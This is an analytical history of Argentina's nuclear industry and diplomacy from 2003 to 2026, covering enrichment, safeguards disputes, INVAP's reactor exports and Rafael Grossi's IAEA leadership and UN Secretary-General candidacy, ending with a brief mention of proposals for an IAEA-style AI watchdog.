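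Grossi's account simplifies the history by making reactor exports sound like a substitute for enrichment. Argentina reduced its enrichment work largely because it had run out of money, and it had sold reactors to Peru before it could enrich uranium. His account is more convincing as a description of what the industry became. By 2007 Argentina had a nuclear achievement that foreigners admired and that did not depend on keeping inspectors out.

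## 2003–2026: new contracts, renewed enrichment and a change of economic policy

In August 2006, while INVAP was finishing OPAL in Sydney, the Argentine government announced a $3.5 billion plan to revive nuclear power at home. The economy was growing again after the 2001 default, and an energy crisis in 2004 had made new sources of electricity urgent. According to *Nuclear Power in Argentina*, an industry profile by the World Nuclear Association, the government would complete Atucha II, extend the lives of Atucha I and Embalse, and build a prototype of CAREM, the small power reactor that CNEA and INVAP had been designing since 1984.

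Work on Atucha II had stopped in 1994, when the plant was 81% complete. Siemens had since merged its nuclear business into a French company, and no other country ran a large reactor of this kind. NA-SA, the state company that operates Argentina's power stations, managed the project itself and looked for specialists in Germany, Spain and Brazil. Atucha II began supplying electricity in June 2014, almost 33 years after construction started. The government wanted nuclear power to provide 15% to 18% of the country's electricity, but in 2024 it provided 7%.

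Merke's observation that Argentina adopted the global rules in the 1990s and turned to technology ten years later fits these dates. In his account, free-market ideology prevailed over technology in the 1990s, and the priority reversed after 2003. But most of the technology predated the 1990s, and Argentina was mainly resuming projects that had run out of money. The military government had ordered Atucha II in 1979, INVAP had enriched its first uranium by 1983, and CAREM dated from 1984.

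Accepting the rules made foreign help easier to get. Between 2015 and 2018 NA-SA refurbished Embalse with Candu Energy, the Canadian company that had taken over the station's original designer. Canada had withdrawn from the station's technology transfer over safeguards forty years earlier, but now it had no reason to object.

### Enrichment resumes

President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner reactivated the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 2010, more than two decades after it had stopped. In February 2015 she announced that Argentina was enriching uranium, though only in small quantities, and CNEA reopened the plant that December. It stopped again in 2018. CNEA had also begun developing a way to separate uranium isotopes with lasers, but in 2016 it was still testing whether the idea worked.

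Argentina had little practical use for the Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant. Embalse runs on natural uranium, and the two Atucha stations use fuel enriched to only about 0.9%. Pilcaniyeu has a nominal capacity of 20,000 separative work units a year, a measure of the effort needed to separate uranium isotopes. In 2023 the World Nuclear Association expected Argentina to need 250,000 to 300,000 units a year from 2032, more than ten times the plant's capacity.

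Weapons need far less enrichment work than a fleet of power stations. About 5,000 units are enough to turn natural uranium into 25 kilograms enriched to 90%, roughly the amount in one simple bomb. A plant of Pilcaniyeu's nominal size could make enough for several bombs a year if its operators rearranged it and it ran reliably, which it had never done. It therefore mattered that Argentina reopened the plant under safeguards.

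CAREM was the only Argentine power reactor that would need properly enriched fuel, and Argentina bought that fuel from Brazil. In June 2016, six months after Pilcaniyeu reopened, a Brazilian state company agreed to supply four tonnes of uranium oxide enriched to between 1.9% and 3.1%. Pilcaniyeu could have enriched that uranium in less than a year at its nominal capacity.

The plant's value was therefore mostly political. Merke records that Argentina opposed plans to place the fuel cycle under international control because they would widen the gap between countries with the technology and those without it. A government with a working enrichment plant could make that argument more credibly than one with a closed plant. Fernández de Kirchner reactivated Pilcaniyeu only three years after OPAL opened, so Argentina's success in selling research reactors had evidently not satisfied its wish to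 enrich uranium.

### The Additional Protocol

Argentina also refused the stricter inspections required by the IAEA's Additional Protocol. The IAEA wrote the protocol after discoveries in Iraq and North Korea showed that ordinary safeguards could miss secret weapons work. Under those safeguards, inspectors routinely visit only places that contain nuclear material. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American research group, explains that the protocol also gives them access to laboratories, uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can take environmental samples over a wide area and follow up suspicions about undeclared sites. By 2026, 144 states had ratified such a protocol.

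According to Merke, Argentina still objected to unequal burdens, and it also saw little difference between requiring the protocol and restricting a country's development. He thought it would be a serious mistake for Argentina to sign without Brazil, since the two countries had built their inspection system together.

The disagreement extended to trade in 2011, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group wanted to make the protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology. Argentina and Brazil opposed this, arguing that their mutual inspections through ABACC gave equivalent assurance. The group decides by consensus, so either country could block the change. Under the compromise, a buyer must have the protocol in force or, "pending this", apply IAEA safeguards that include a regional accounting system.

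Merke describes the compromise as recognition of the four-party agreement as an alternative to the protocol. The words "pending this" suggest only a temporary exemption, but the group set no end date. The technical argument for treating the agreement and the protocol as equal was also poor, because the protocol is mainly meant to find undeclared plants, and ABACC is weakest at that. Argentina and Brazil got their exemption largely because they belonged to the group.

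Argentina has lost little by refusing the protocol. The United States made a nuclear cooperation agreement with it without requiring it to sign, and INVAP still won its largest European contract. According to NoticiasNet's *El Gobierno busca renovar su acuerdo nuclear con Estados Unidos* (2026), the Argentine government wants a new agreement with Washington by the end of 2026. American law now requires the president to justify to Congress any such agreement with a country that lacks the protocol. The Trump administration did this for Saudi Arabia, so the requirement is probably less of an obstacle for Argentina. Argentina had still not signed the protocol in October 2026.

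Costa finds that after 2000 Brazil pursued technological autonomy and international status while Argentina pursued foreign markets, yet both refused the protocol. A government that cared only about markets might well have signed, because signing would have reassured customers without reducing INVAP's sales. The refusal and the return to enrichment are good evidence that Argentina, even as a treaty member, still had two older ambitions that did not require a bomb: to master the fuel cycle and to be treated as the equal of countries with larger programmes.

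### Winning the Dutch reactor twice

INVAP's largest export contract since OPAL is for PALLAS, a reactor at Petten in the Netherlands. It will replace the High Flux Reactor, which opened in 1960 and in 2018 supplied about 60% of Europe's medical isotopes and 30% of the world's, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The Dutch opened a tender in December 2007 and in June 2009 ranked INVAP's offer above those of a South Korean institute and Areva TA (formerly Technicatome), the French company that INVAP had beaten in Australia. The Dutch authorities then dropped the project for economic reasons. A new foundation revived it in 2015, and the same three competitors submitted bids in March 2017. INVAP, now partnered with Dutch construction and engineering firms, signed the contract on 24 January 2018. The preparation phase was worth up to €40 million, and the later phases several hundred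 million more.

The official Argentine announcement, published by INVAP (2018), said such exports strengthened Argentina's position as "a trustworthy country in the nuclear field for peaceful purposes". It thus presented Argentina's good reputation as a result of the sale, reversing the usual argument that the sale was a reward for that reputation. Both could be true, since each successful project gives the next buyer's government less to worry about.

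INVAP's role in PALLAS has narrowed since 2018. Its consortium, ICHOS, was originally going to design and build the reactor. INVAP later bought out its two Dutch partners, as El Cronista's *La estatal INVAP adquiere por una millonaria suma dos empresas en Holanda* reported, and now owns all of ICHOS. But in December 2023 the client, NRG PALLAS, hired the Spanish company FCC to construct the reactor and the surrounding buildings. NRG PALLAS's *Partners* lists ICHOS as responsible for the design, parts of the implementation and commissioning. INVAP therefore keeps the work that requires the most nuclear knowledge.

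The Dutch health ministry approved construction on 1 October 2025. Workers have since been pouring the underground floors, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Pallas hot cell contract signed* gives 2032 as the date for full commercial operation, 25 years after the first tender.

### A small Saudi reactor and a large question about inspection

INVAP's reactor in Riyadh has a power of only 30 kilowatts, about a thirtieth of the power of the one the company built in Algeria. It is suitable for training but of no use for making weapons material. It would need more than 450 years to make five kilograms of plutonium, even at the rate for a natural-uranium reactor, which is a gram a day for each megawatt. Construction began in November 2018, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

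Saudi Arabia had almost no inspections. It belonged to the NPT but had a Small Quantities Protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures for countries with very little nuclear material. In March 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had also said that if Iran developed a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. Outsiders therefore paid more attention to the reactor than its size deserved.

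Grossi told reporters in Riyadh that INVAP had finished the fuel and was ready to ship it, but that Saudi Arabia would need full safeguards once it had a working reactor (Magid and El Yaakoubi, *IAEA chief says Saudi research reactor almost complete*). The IAEA had been asking for the move to full safeguards for years, and Saudi Arabia's Small Quantities Protocol ended on 31 December 2024 (IAEA, *INFCIRC/746/Mod.1*, 2024). The Argentine sale helped by making the question urgent, but the Saudis also had their own reasons to look cooperative, including wanting foreign companies to build them large power stations.

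The reactor is complete but still has no fuel, according to a September 2026 listing by the Arms Control Association. In late 2025 its operator was seeking a licence to start it up, according to ENULA's *La ARN firmó memorando de entendimiento con la Comisión Reguladora Nuclear* (2025). The old safeguards arrangement cannot explain the delay since January 2025.

Washington was also on better terms with the buyer, Saudi Arabia, than it had been with Iran, since it was seeking Saudi nuclear business itself.

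### Brazil, India, Uganda and the orders that never came

Brazil chose an Argentine design for its large research reactor, the RMB. In May 2013, INVAP won contracts for the RMB and for RA-10, a similar reactor near Buenos Aires, both modelled on OPAL. Together the two reactors would be able to supply about 40% of the world's demand for medical isotopes. INVAP announced a further RMB contract in May 2025. Brazil's choice was a considerable compliment from a country that had once raced Argentina to build the first enrichment plant, but Brazil has been slow to build the reactor.

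INVAP (2023) also lists an isotope plant in India among its completed work. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban on reactor sales to countries without full-scope safeguards, mainly because the United States wanted it to. Argentina had returned to the nuclear market through restraint, but the exemption gave India, a larger country with more powerful friends, access to foreign reactors and fuel without requiring it to give up its weapons or accept full inspection.

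INVAP's work in Uganda is at an early stage. The company announced in September 2024 that it would export know-how to Uganda, and in July 2025 that it had begun geotechnical studies, which test whether the ground at a site can support a nuclear plant. The two governments' export accord may lead to a reactor, but these studies are worth far less than a contract to build one.

Other bids have failed. In February 2016 INVAP joined its old rival Areva TA to offer South Africa a research reactor and a power reactor, and South Africa has built neither. Saudi Arabia considered CAREM for desalinating seawater, and in 2015 INVAP helped set up a joint company there, but CAREM was never finished. Offers to Thailand and Syria in the 1990s had also failed, as had the first Dutch award.

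The talk *Presentación Reunión LAS/ANS* (Ordoñez, 2023) classified large research reactors as ducks, penguins and pigeons according to how many jobs they can do. RA-10 and the RMB are ducks because they make isotopes, supply neutron beams and test materials, while OPAL is a penguin because it does only the first two. The talk was also unusually frank about the order book. It listed expected starting dates of 2024 for RA-10, 2025 for the Saudi reactor and 2030 for PALLAS, each with a question mark, and gave only a question mark for the RMB. All three dates have since slipped.

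OPAL is therefore still INVAP's newest operating export reactor, 20 years after it first reached full power. The company has won important contracts since then, but its reputation abroad still depends on a few completed reactors.

### Spending cuts and the end of CAREM

Javier Milei became president in December 2023 and set out to cut public spending quickly. CAREM was the most prominent nuclear project hit by these cuts. It was Argentina's first domestically designed power reactor and an early example of a small modular reactor, a type that manufacturers hope to build in series and deliver largely prefabricated. Its cooling water circulates because hot water rises and cold water sinks, so the reactor needs no main pumps.

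The project was in trouble before Milei took office. Workers poured the first concrete in February 2014, when CNEA expected the project to cost about $446 million. The main contractor stopped work in November 2019, blaming late payments, design changes and missing technical documents, and construction resumed only under a new agreement in 2021. In May 2024 CNEA's new president, Germán Guido Lavalle, ordered a review of the engineering. Construction stopped that year, in May or September depending on the account, with the prototype about two-thirds complete. Hundreds of workers lost their jobs, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Performance Report*.

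Officials argued that CAREM could not become commercially viable, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Argentina balances nuclear priorities*. They preferred the ACR-300, a larger reactor that INVAP was designing. In March 2025 Demian Reidel, then in charge of nuclear policy, said that Argentina would install four at Atucha, with the first operating by 2030. Adriana Serquis, a former president of CNEA, objected that the design "has no engineering detail of any kind".

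### Private capital

An American investor, the Ansari Group, bought the ACR-300 patent and formed Meitner Energy with INVAP's US subsidiary. In July 2026 Meitner proposed to build the first 300-megawatt unit at Atucha for $1.2 billion. World Nuclear News' *Argentina announces privately-financed SMR plan* (2026) quotes Milei's spokesman calling it the first nuclear reactor financed entirely with private capital. NA-SA would have the right to operate and maintain the unit.

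The price looks low beside other Argentine projects:

| Project | Cost | Capacity | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAREM prototype, initial estimate | $446 million | 25 MW | about $17,800 |
| Large Chinese reactor, 2015 estimate | $7 billion | 1,150 MW | about $6,100 |
| ACR-300, 2026 proposal | $1.2 billion | 300 MW | $4,000 |
| Embalse refurbishment, completed | $2.15 billion | 608 MW | about $3,500 |

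Meitner expects to build a new type of reactor for little more per kilowatt than Argentina paid to refurbish an old one, although the figures come from different years and a prototype always costs more per kilowatt. It also expects construction to take five years after it receives its licences, so the original target of 2030 is no longer realistic. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report* rates the project's readiness as low to moderate, because the design still needs a licence and the investors have not made their final decision.

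The government also wants private investors to own part of the existing power stations. In September 2025 it authorised the sale of 44% of NA-SA by public tender and up to 5% to employees, with the state keeping 51%. In May 2026 CNEA published a policy with four priorities: exports of high-value technology, energy security, the preservation of national technological capacity, and regional leadership. CNEA's leaders had wanted both regional leadership and autonomy in the 1960s, but the 2026 policy did not list autonomy as a separate priority.

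The choice of reactor shows the change most clearly. CNEA chose natural uranium in the 1960s so that no foreign government could cut off its fuel. The ACR-300 needs enriched uranium, which Argentina imports from the United States. A reactor of that size would use about 35,000 separative work units a year, more than Pilcaniyeu could supply at full capacity.

American money might eventually revive uranium enrichment in Argentina, which Carter's officials had tried to prevent. *¿Qué se hace con el uranio argentino?* (Abel 2026) reports that CNEA is passing its method of making uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use, to the state company Dioxitek. The American firm NANO Nuclear Energy has offered to invest more than $230 million in a Dioxitek plant that would produce the gas. In 2025 the two companies also agreed to study adding an enrichment line.

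Milei's government has dropped other partners. The small reactors appear to have replaced the large one that China had agreed to supply. In July 2026 Argentina ended its 2015 nuclear agreement with Russia. *Ruptura estratégica* (2026), an article in the Argentine nuclear magazine U-238, linked that decision to the government's alignment with the West.

NA-SA has begun to sell its experience of running power stations. It signed a cooperation memorandum with Candu Energy in November 2025 and another with Romania's nuclear operator in July 2026. Romania is refurbishing a reactor of the same type as Embalse, where Argentine engineers recently did the same work. The first sale of components to Candu Energy, a set of shielding plugs, brought in a little over $1 million, according to U-238's *Argentina da un salto al mercado nuclear global con la primera exportación* (2026). The memoranda could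 lead to larger orders but do not commit the customers to buy anything.

### RA-10 and the argument about state orders

The 30-megawatt RA-10 reactor is the main nuclear project that survived the cuts. CNEA started it in 2010 to replace RA-3, which has made the country's isotopes since 1967, and INVAP is the main contractor. In September 2026 officials announced that RA-10 was 96% complete, with 530 people working on it. The percentage refers to the assembly of equipment and systems, which had earlier stood at 52% (Acuña Heier, 2026, *Energía Nuclear*). Commissioning could begin before the end of 2026 if the regulator grants a licence, and the reactor should enter operation in 2027.

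World Nuclear News' *Argentina aims for 2027 launch of RA-10 multipurpose reactor* (2026) reports that RA-10 could produce about 20% of the molybdenum-99 the world uses, far more than Argentina needs. The government wants private investors to finance the isotope-processing plant and help sell the isotopes, while the state keeps strategic control. Private investment makes sense here because the state has already paid for the reactor and the product has an established market.

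The government argues that Argentina has spent more than 70 years acquiring nuclear knowledge and too little time earning money from it. Federico Ramos Napoli, the secretary of nuclear affairs, presented Meitner's proposal as proof that technical skill turns into investment and jobs under the right conditions. He has also promised to give more weight to the business case for each project. Caldero (2026) reported in *Argentina Takes Its Nuclear Export Plan to Vienna* that Argentina took this message to the IAEA's annual conference in September 2026, where it presented a strategy for selling technology abroad. Apud, who supports the changes, thinks the industry has the prestige and skill to succeed. The government's best evidence is CAREM, which was still not a working reactor after ten years of public construction.

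Critics think the government is using up that knowledge without replacing it. Alfredo Caro, a nuclear specialist, told Vázquez that the government supported Meitner but was destroying the Argentine nuclear sector (*Alfredo Caro*, 2026). *Especialistas culpan al Gobierno por generar una crisis en el sector nuclear* (Primera Fuente, 2026) reports that CNEA researchers and staff complained to an economy committee in August 2026 about stalled projects and the loss of trained people. Mario Mariscotti, a former research director of CNEA, said in a November interview that its good people were leaving (Abel, *Mario Mariscotti*, 2026).

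INVAP's export history supports the critics. Its reactors for Algeria and Egypt both drew on designs meant for Argentina. INVAP signed contracts for large export reactors in 1992, 2000 and 2018. A company that wins such an order about once a decade needs other work to keep its engineers, and much of that work has come from the Argentine state. INVAP also makes satellites and radars, and *Radares para Malvinas y la IA soberana* (Himitian, 2026) lists artificial intelligence among its new ventures. These can keep the company in business, but they do not train people to design reactor cores.

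RA-10 complicates both arguments. The government that critics accuse of dismantling the sector has brought the reactor close to completion, but the state ordered and paid for it. With CAREM stopped, INVAP's next reactor in Argentina after RA-10 depends on whether Meitner's investors decide to build one.

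## 2010–2026: Rafael Grossi, the IAEA and the bid to lead the United Nations

Rafael Grossi's career is Argentina's other major nuclear success since it joined the treaties. When he took office as Director General in December 2019, he recalled a day in Patagonia more than 30 years earlier when, as a young diplomat, he watched Argentina's president show Brazil's president a secret enrichment plant. This was almost certainly José Sarney's visit to Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. According to the IAEA's *Record of the First Meeting* (2020), Grossi called it a defining moment because it taught him that diplomacy could transform such situations.

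Grossi has spent most of his working life on arms control. He held a senior post at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and in 2010 he joined the IAEA as chief of cabinet to its Director General, Yukiya Amano. According to the Buenos Aires Times' *Grossi one of four candidates for top job at UN nuclear watchdog*, he travelled to Tehran with the team whose November 2011 report detailed Iran's past military nuclear work. He returned to Argentina's service in 2013 as ambassador in Vienna. While there he became the first person to chair the Nuclear Suppliers Group for two consecutive years, and other governments chose him to preside over the 2020 conference reviewing the NPT.

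### How the IAEA chooses its head

Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board appoints the Director General for four years and the General Conference, where every member state has one vote, approves the choice. Each year the outgoing Board gives 13 of its 35 seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, including at least one from each region, and the General Conference elects the other 22. Argentina and Brazil have long shared the Latin American place among the 13, which Argentina gained through its technology decades before it accepted full inspection.

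Most Board decisions need a simple majority, but appointing a new Director General needs two-thirds. If every member votes, that means 24 votes, so it takes 12 members to block a candidate.

The Director General runs the inspectorate and decides what to report to the Board and how bluntly. He cannot make a country open a site that its agreements do not cover. If inspectors find a breach, the Board decides whether to take it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Statute places the Director General under the Board's control and forbids him to seek or accept instructions from any government. Member states promise not to try to influence him.

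### Four ballots in 2019

Amano died in July 2019, and four people competed to succeed him. Grossi's opponents were Cornel Feruta of Romania, the agency's acting head; Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso, head of the test-ban treaty organisation; and Marta Žiaková, Slovakia's chief nuclear regulator (Webb and Kimball, 2019, *Argentine Selected to Lead IAEA*). All four promised to help more countries use nuclear technology, but only Grossi stressed the need to reform the agency's bureaucracy.

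Argentina's government campaigned hard for Grossi. President Mauricio Macri met Grossi to confirm his support, and one section of the foreign ministry put its whole staff to work on the campaign, according to El Cronista. Macri lost his bid for re-election on 27 October, two days before the Board's final vote.

Žiaková was out of the race before formal voting began. On the first ballot Grossi received 15 votes, Feruta 14 and Zerbo five, according to the IAEA (2019). Zerbo then dropped out, and on the second ballot Feruta led by 17 to 16. Grossi moved ahead by 20 to 14 on 28 October and won the next day by 24 to 10, with one abstention.

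Between the second ballot and the last, Feruta lost at least seven supporters. Argentina's nuclear record was the same on both days, so it cannot explain why they changed their minds. They may have come to prefer Grossi, received promises from either side, or wanted to end the deadlock.

### Six Directors General

If the IAEA's members used the post to reward restraint, previous holders should have come from countries that had given up a nuclear option. At first sight several of them did:

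| Director General | Term | Country | The country's nuclear history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling Cole | 1957–61 | United States | Built and used the first nuclear weapons |
| Sigvard Eklund | 1961–81 | Sweden | Studied a bomb until the late 1960s; joined the NPT in 1970 |
| Hans Blix | 1981–97 | Sweden | Had closed the option and built nuclear power stations |
| Mohamed ElBaradei | 1997–2009 | Egypt | Showed interest in a bomb in the 1960s; joined the NPT in 1981 |
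| Yukiya Amano | 2009–19 | Japan | Suffered two atomic bombings; joined the NPT in 1976; enriches uranium and reprocesses fuel |
| Rafael Grossi | Since 2019 | Argentina | Learned to enrich uranium outside the treaties; joined the NPT in 1995 |

The pattern is weaker evidence of a reward than it looks. Eklund took office while Sweden was still studying a bomb, so his appointment cannot have rewarded Sweden's later decision to stop. Countries with enough nuclear expertise to produce a strong candidate are also the most likely to have considered a weapon. In 2009 the Board chose Amano over Abdul Minty of South Africa, the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all.

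Argentina did not have the best record of restraint among the four countries with candidates in 2019. Romania's communist government had secretly separated a little plutonium, and its democratic successor reported this to the IAEA in 1992. Romania, Slovakia and Burkina Faso had all accepted the Additional Protocol, while Argentina was still refusing it, so a Board that wanted to reward openness to inspection could have chosen any of the other three.

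Arguments about who should lead the IAEA more often concerned geography. The IAEA's *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General* (1991) records a complaint by the Philippines that every Director General had come from one of two Western countries. The General Conference had asked the Board three times in the 1980s to give particular consideration to candidates from developing countries. Most of the Board members consulted in 1991 did not want to bind themselves to a policy, but the next three Directors General came from Egypt, Japan and Argentina.

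When Argentina's foreign minister, Jorge Faurie, presented Grossi's candidacy in September 2019, he said that Latin America had pioneered the nuclear-weapon-free zone yet was the only region that had never led the IAEA (Faurie, in *Intervención del Embajador Jorge Faurie*). In fact, Eastern Europe had never led it either, so Feruta, from Romania, could have made the same claim. Faurie also described Argentina's power stations, its mastery of the fuel cycle and its reputation as a reliable supplier, so the speech as a whole presented Argentina as a country that had accepted limits and kept its technology.

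### What governments said

The Board votes in secret, so there is no public explanation of each government's choice. The closest substitute is the speeches delegates gave on 2 December 2019, when the General Conference approved Grossi's appointment. They are weak evidence, because the delegates were congratulating Grossi after he had already won, and many of their countries had no seat on the Board.

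Nearly 90 governments spoke that afternoon, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Second Meeting* (2020). Only seven mentioned Latin America's ban on nuclear weapons or the mutual inspections between Argentina and Brazil, and all seven were Latin American. Ecuador's delegate came closest to calling the post a reward. He said Grossi's election showed that members recognized the region's commitments to forgo nuclear weapons and accept full safeguards. Paraguay's delegate praised the inspection agency, ABACC, as a sign of the region's dedication to peace. Only Hungary's delegate mentioned Argentina's large nuclear industry.

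That morning, Belgium's delegate had said on behalf of the Western European Group that it was "entirely fitting" for a Latin American to lead the agency, because the Treaty of Tlatelolco had created the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in a populated region. Argentina was an odd country to benefit from this argument, since Mexico had led the work on the treaty and Argentina had declined to ratify it for more than 26 years.

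The five permanent members of the Security Council all praised Grossi's experience or skill, and none mentioned Argentina's treaties or inspections. The American delegate listed his posts, including the chairmanship of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the planned presidency of the NPT conference. Brazil's delegate said Latin American and Caribbean countries had unanimously supported him for his professional merits, and also thanked him for helping to strengthen ABACC.

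### Record, career or powerful friends

Grossi's career explains the Board's choice better than Argentina's record does. He knew the agency from the inside, had represented a member state there and had led difficult negotiations among its largest members. His experience also explains why the Board chose him rather than a diplomat from Brazil, which had accepted the same inspections as Argentina. Feruta knew the agency equally well but had led fewer international negotiations.

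Argentina's restraint did, however, make Grossi eligible for the posts that later made him a strong candidate. Only diplomats from member states can chair the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and only those from parties to the NPT can expect to preside over its review conference. Argentina had joined neither by 1985, so an Argentine diplomat could not have held either post then. Dozens of other countries met the same conditions, so restraint did not make his rise likely.

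The Jerusalem Post reports that Brazil and the United States supported Grossi early, which also helped him. The United States was putting heavy pressure on Iran at the time and may have liked his part in the earlier investigation, though its delegate in Vienna did not give this as a reason. But Grossi was still one vote behind on the second ballot, so American and Brazilian support was not enough. He needed a two-thirds majority, which meant winning over governments that had first preferred another candidate.

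Argentina's restraint was therefore probably necessary for Grossi's success and one of several arguments in his favour, but not the reason the Board chose him. The delay also suggests this, because the Board would have had little reason to wait 28 years, and to pass over Argentina in 1997 and 2009, if it were rewarding the country for accepting inspection in 1991.

### What the office brought Argentina

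Argentina's government treated Grossi's appointment as a national achievement. In its announcement, *Ambassador Rafael Grossi appointed as IAEA Director General* (2019), the Foreign Ministry called his candidacy "very important to the country". Another Argentine diplomat, Gustavo Zlauvinen, took Grossi's place as president of the NPT review conference, which finally met in 2022. Argentine diplomats therefore led both the IAEA and the review of a treaty that Argentina had long criticized.

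The practical gains for Argentina are harder to find. Grossi could not take instructions from Buenos Aires, and his work could even inconvenience Argentine exporters. He told Saudi Arabia, for example, to accept full safeguards before INVAP's reactor there received its fuel. INVAP has not won a new order for a large export reactor since he took office, and Argentina still has not adopted the Additional Protocol, even with an Argentine heading the agency.

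Foreign governments were evidently satisfied with Grossi himself. The Board reappointed him by acclamation in March 2023, Orissa Post reported, whereas his 2019 appointment had been contested. The General Conference approved his second term that September, again with Brazil's support, according to O Mundo Diplomático (2023).

### Ukraine and Iran

Two wars made Grossi far better known than most heads of technical agencies. In March 2022, Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the largest in Europe. That September, Grossi led a team across the front line to the plant and left inspectors there to monitor its safety. He could not make Russia return the plant, but he kept talking to the Russian and Ukrainian governments.

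Grossi's work on Iran made him more enemies. On 12 June 2025, after he issued a critical report, the Board passed a resolution finding that Iran was breaching its safeguards obligations. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the resolution, and Russia and China voted against it. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites nine days later. Iranian officials accused Grossi of providing a pretext for the attacks, although he had said publicly that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

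These crises showed governments that Grossi would travel to dangerous places and negotiate with hostile leaders, which is useful experience for a Secretary-General. They also required him to take positions on the disputes that most divided the permanent members of the Security Council, whose consent he would need. He therefore had more to explain than a candidate from an agency less involved in such disputes.

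### The race for Secretary-General

António Guterres's second term as UN Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026. The General Assembly appoints his successor on the Security Council's recommendation. A candidate needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. Any one of those five can therefore block Grossi, who could win the IAEA post even with ten governments voting against him.

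The Council measures support for candidates in informal secret ballots called straw polls. Xinhua's *Security Council holds 8th straw poll on candidates for next UN chief* (2026) explains that members mark each candidate "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed". In some rounds the five permanent members use ballots of a different colour, which shows how many of them object but not which ones. The Council does not publish the results, but they leak quickly.

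President Javier Milei's government nominated Grossi but was somewhat late in preparing for his candidacy. In June 2026, after months of arrears, Argentina paid $15 million that it owed the UN (Rosemberg, 2026, *Argentina pagó su deuda con la ONU*). The foreign minister, Pablo Quirno, renewed the government's backing for Grossi the day before he was due to present Argentina's claim to the Falkland Islands to the UN's decolonisation committee. Argentina presents this claim every year, but Britain, which controls the islands, can veto candidates for Secretary-General.

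In the first poll, on 30 July, Grossi came third, behind Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice president of Costa Rica who heads the UN's trade and development body, and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana's UN ambassador. Argentina's government remained confident, according to *Rafael Grossi sufrió un revés en la primera votación* (Rosemberg, 2026). Grossi lost ground on 18 September but recovered on 29 September, with three more supporters and one fewer opponent (Idiart, 2026, *Grossi recuperó terreno en la carrera para liderar la ONU*). By 7 October he was second.

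The coloured ballots of 16 October showed that two permanent members opposed Grossi and that two also opposed each of his main rivals, as Idiart (2026) reported in *Grossi mejoró, pero la carrera por la ONU sigue trabada*. On both 30 October and 5 November, Grossi received nine votes to encourage, four to discourage and two neutral. Nine votes would have been just enough for a recommendation without the veto, though Grynspan had more support.

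His support then fell. Goldberg (2026), in *A New Twist in the Race for UN Secretary-General*, had counted him among three real contenders before the ninth poll, on 20 November. After that poll, the American ambassador urged candidates without enough support to step aside, according to Massoud (2026), in *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*. Grossi stayed in. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives the leading results of the tenth poll, on 30 November:

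| Candidate | Country | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan | Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh | United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett | Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi | Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

At least four Council members who had not opposed Grossi in the 5 November poll now opposed him. Only two members had been neutral in that poll, so at least two of the new opponents must have supported him then.

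### Who is to blame for the vetoes

Many of Grossi's critics in Argentina are really objecting to President Milei. Política Argentina's *Grossi cae en la ONU* (2026) attributes the result to the diplomatic damage done by Milei's policies, citing his attacks on the UN and rising tension with Britain over the Falklands. The political analyst Patricio Giusto had discussed this danger, including possible vetoes by China and Britain, two months earlier in Perfil's *Por qué Milei puede provocar que Rafael Grossi pierda las elecciones* (2026).

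Their explanation is plausible. Milei's alignment with Washington has given Russia and China grievances against Argentina, and Britain has its own over the Falklands. Three permanent members voted to discourage Grossi, but the ballot is secret, and the matching number may be a coincidence. Russia and China also had reason to dislike Grossi's work on Iran, regardless of their views on Milei.

Milei's foreign policy is also a poor explanation for the race as a whole. Argentina was already aligned with Washington when Grossi's support grew in September and October. Nusseibeh, a former UN ambassador who entered on 21 October, gave the Council another candidate, though Grossi still had nine supporters two weeks later. All three candidates ahead of him are women, and campaigners have pressed for the first female Secretary-General in the UN's 81 years.

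Nuclear restraint has little visible effect on the order of the candidates. Costa Rica and Guyana have never had nuclear programmes. The United Arab Emirates runs nuclear power stations but promised the United States in 2009 not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, a larger concession than Argentina ever made. If the Council were rewarding countries for giving up sensitive technology, Nusseibeh would have a better claim than Grossi.

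The contest also shows how much a candidate depends on his government. Grossi must keep his distance from Buenos Aires as Director General, but as a candidate he needed Argentina to campaign for him, and other governments could oppose him because of their disputes with it. When he sought the IAEA post in 2019, Argentina had few disputes with major powers that could have lost him the job, and none of those powers had a veto.

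The Council had not held another poll by 4 December. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group told the Associated Press that most diplomats were focusing on Grynspan and Nusseibeh, but that the standoff could still bring in new candidates. The UN Charter, according to Perfil's *Bloqueo en Naciones Unidas* (2026), sets no procedure for a vacancy on 1 January. Some diplomats expect a senior UN official to act as caretaker. Grossi has less to lose than most of his rivals because his IAEA term runs until December 2027.

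## 2023–2026: the comparison with states asked to forgo frontier AI

In 2023 the IAEA, which Grossi leads, became a popular model for governing AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested on 6 June that a similar body could oversee AI worldwide, according to The Star's *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI* (2023). António Guterres endorsed the idea six days later, according to Organiser's *UN chief backs proposal of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023).

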